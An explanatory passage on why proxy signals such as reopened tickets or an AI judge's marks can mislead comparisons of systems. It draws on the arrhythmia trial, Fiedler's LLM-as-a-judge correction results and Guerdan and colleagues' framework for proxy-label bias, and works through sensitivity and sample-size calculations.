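A surrogate can predict an outcome well without showing whether a change improved that outcome. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients in whom the drugs had done this. In 1989 it found that patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died more often than those on a placebo. Similarly, a reopened ticket may be a good sign of an error under the old software, but this doesn't show that new software with fewer reopened tickets makes fewer errors.

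Past changes provide better evidence. If a shop has updated its software twelve times and reviewed a random sample before and after each update, it can see whether signals and errors usually moved together. Gupta and colleagues did something close to this when they compared successive versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent. However, each update is only one data point, so the shop has just twelve even if it handles millions of tickets, and the thirteenth update may be of a different kind.

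Correcting the signals does not help if the correction assumes equal s and f when they differ. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small AI models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma scored 4.8 percentage points higher. An AI judge marked the answers, and Fiedler tried several ways of correcting its marks.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
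|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same s and f for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate s and f | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted PPI, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made an already wrong estimate much worse and appeared to rule out the true gap. The judge marked Qwen's answers far more accurately than Gemma's (s − f was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma). Only weighted PPI clearly gave the right direction for the gap, and even its interval missed the true value.

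Fiedler recommends estimating s − f separately for each system, with confidence intervals, before comparing them. A low value for either system, or a clear difference between the two values, is a reason to distrust the comparison. A comparison can pass these checks and still be wrong. On mathematics questions, the two values looked similar and Gemma was ahead by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

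### Where a proxy can go wrong

Guerdan and colleagues' framework for proxy labels helps show which of these problems a better experiment would solve. Their causal diagram links the recorded facts of a case, the facts that only a human decision-maker could see, the decision, the outcome people care about, and the proxy in the data. They use it to identify five sources of bias. The earlier discussion covered two of them, outcome measurement error and selective labels.

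The other three also arise when a decision affects what happens next. *Intervention effects* occur when the decision changes the outcome. A school might tutor the students its model expects to fail, and if the tutoring works, the model's predictions will look wrong. *Selection bias* occurs when past decisions depended on the type of case, so some types are overrepresented in the data. *Confounding* occurs when something unrecorded affected both the decision and the outcome. A support worker who hears that a caller is angry may transfer the call to a manager, and angry callers are also more likely to complain.

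Randomly assigning customers to two systems prevents selection bias and confounding from distorting the comparison, but it does not remove measurement error or selective labels. Customers in one group may still be less likely to notice the mistakes they receive, and a stricter fraud model will still leave more of its wrongly declined payments undetected. A randomised test that counts only complaints can therefore misestimate errors even when it measures complaints precisely.

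Guerdan and colleagues also separate two steps that developers often merge. A *measurement model* is an assumption about how the proxy relates to the real outcome, and a *prediction model* learns to predict the proxy. Ordinary accuracy tests check only the prediction model. The model deployed on the child-abuse hotline that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied predicted whether a child would later be removed from home. Such a model missed some cases that hotline workers treated as high risk, perhaps because a family can need urgent help even when the child doesn't have to leave. A model could therefore predict removals perfectly and still fail to flag those children.

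Guerdan and colleagues suggest checking a measurement model by training a model on one proxy and testing whether it also predicts others. A shop could test whether a model trained on reopened tickets predicts successful appeals and corrected refunds. If it does, the proxies probably have something in common, but that could be customers' readiness to complain. Researchers can also test a method on artificial data for which they know the truth, but the results are only as reliable as their assumptions about how the errors arise.

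They also suggest *sensitivity analysis*, which means working out how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the old system has a signal rate of 3.4% and an error rate of 5%, and the new system has a signal rate of 3.0%. If s is 30% and f is 2% for both, the new system's error rate is 3.6%. But if the new system's sensitivity were 22%, its error rate would also be 5%, and at any lower sensitivity its error rate would be higher than the old system's.

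The shop could try to rule this out by measuring each system's sensitivity. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, distinguishing a sensitivity of 30% from one of 22% takes about 470 errors from each system. Finding that many by random review would mean checking more than 9,000 resolutions per system. Comparing the error rates directly, 5% against 3.6%, would take only about 3,100 resolutions per system.
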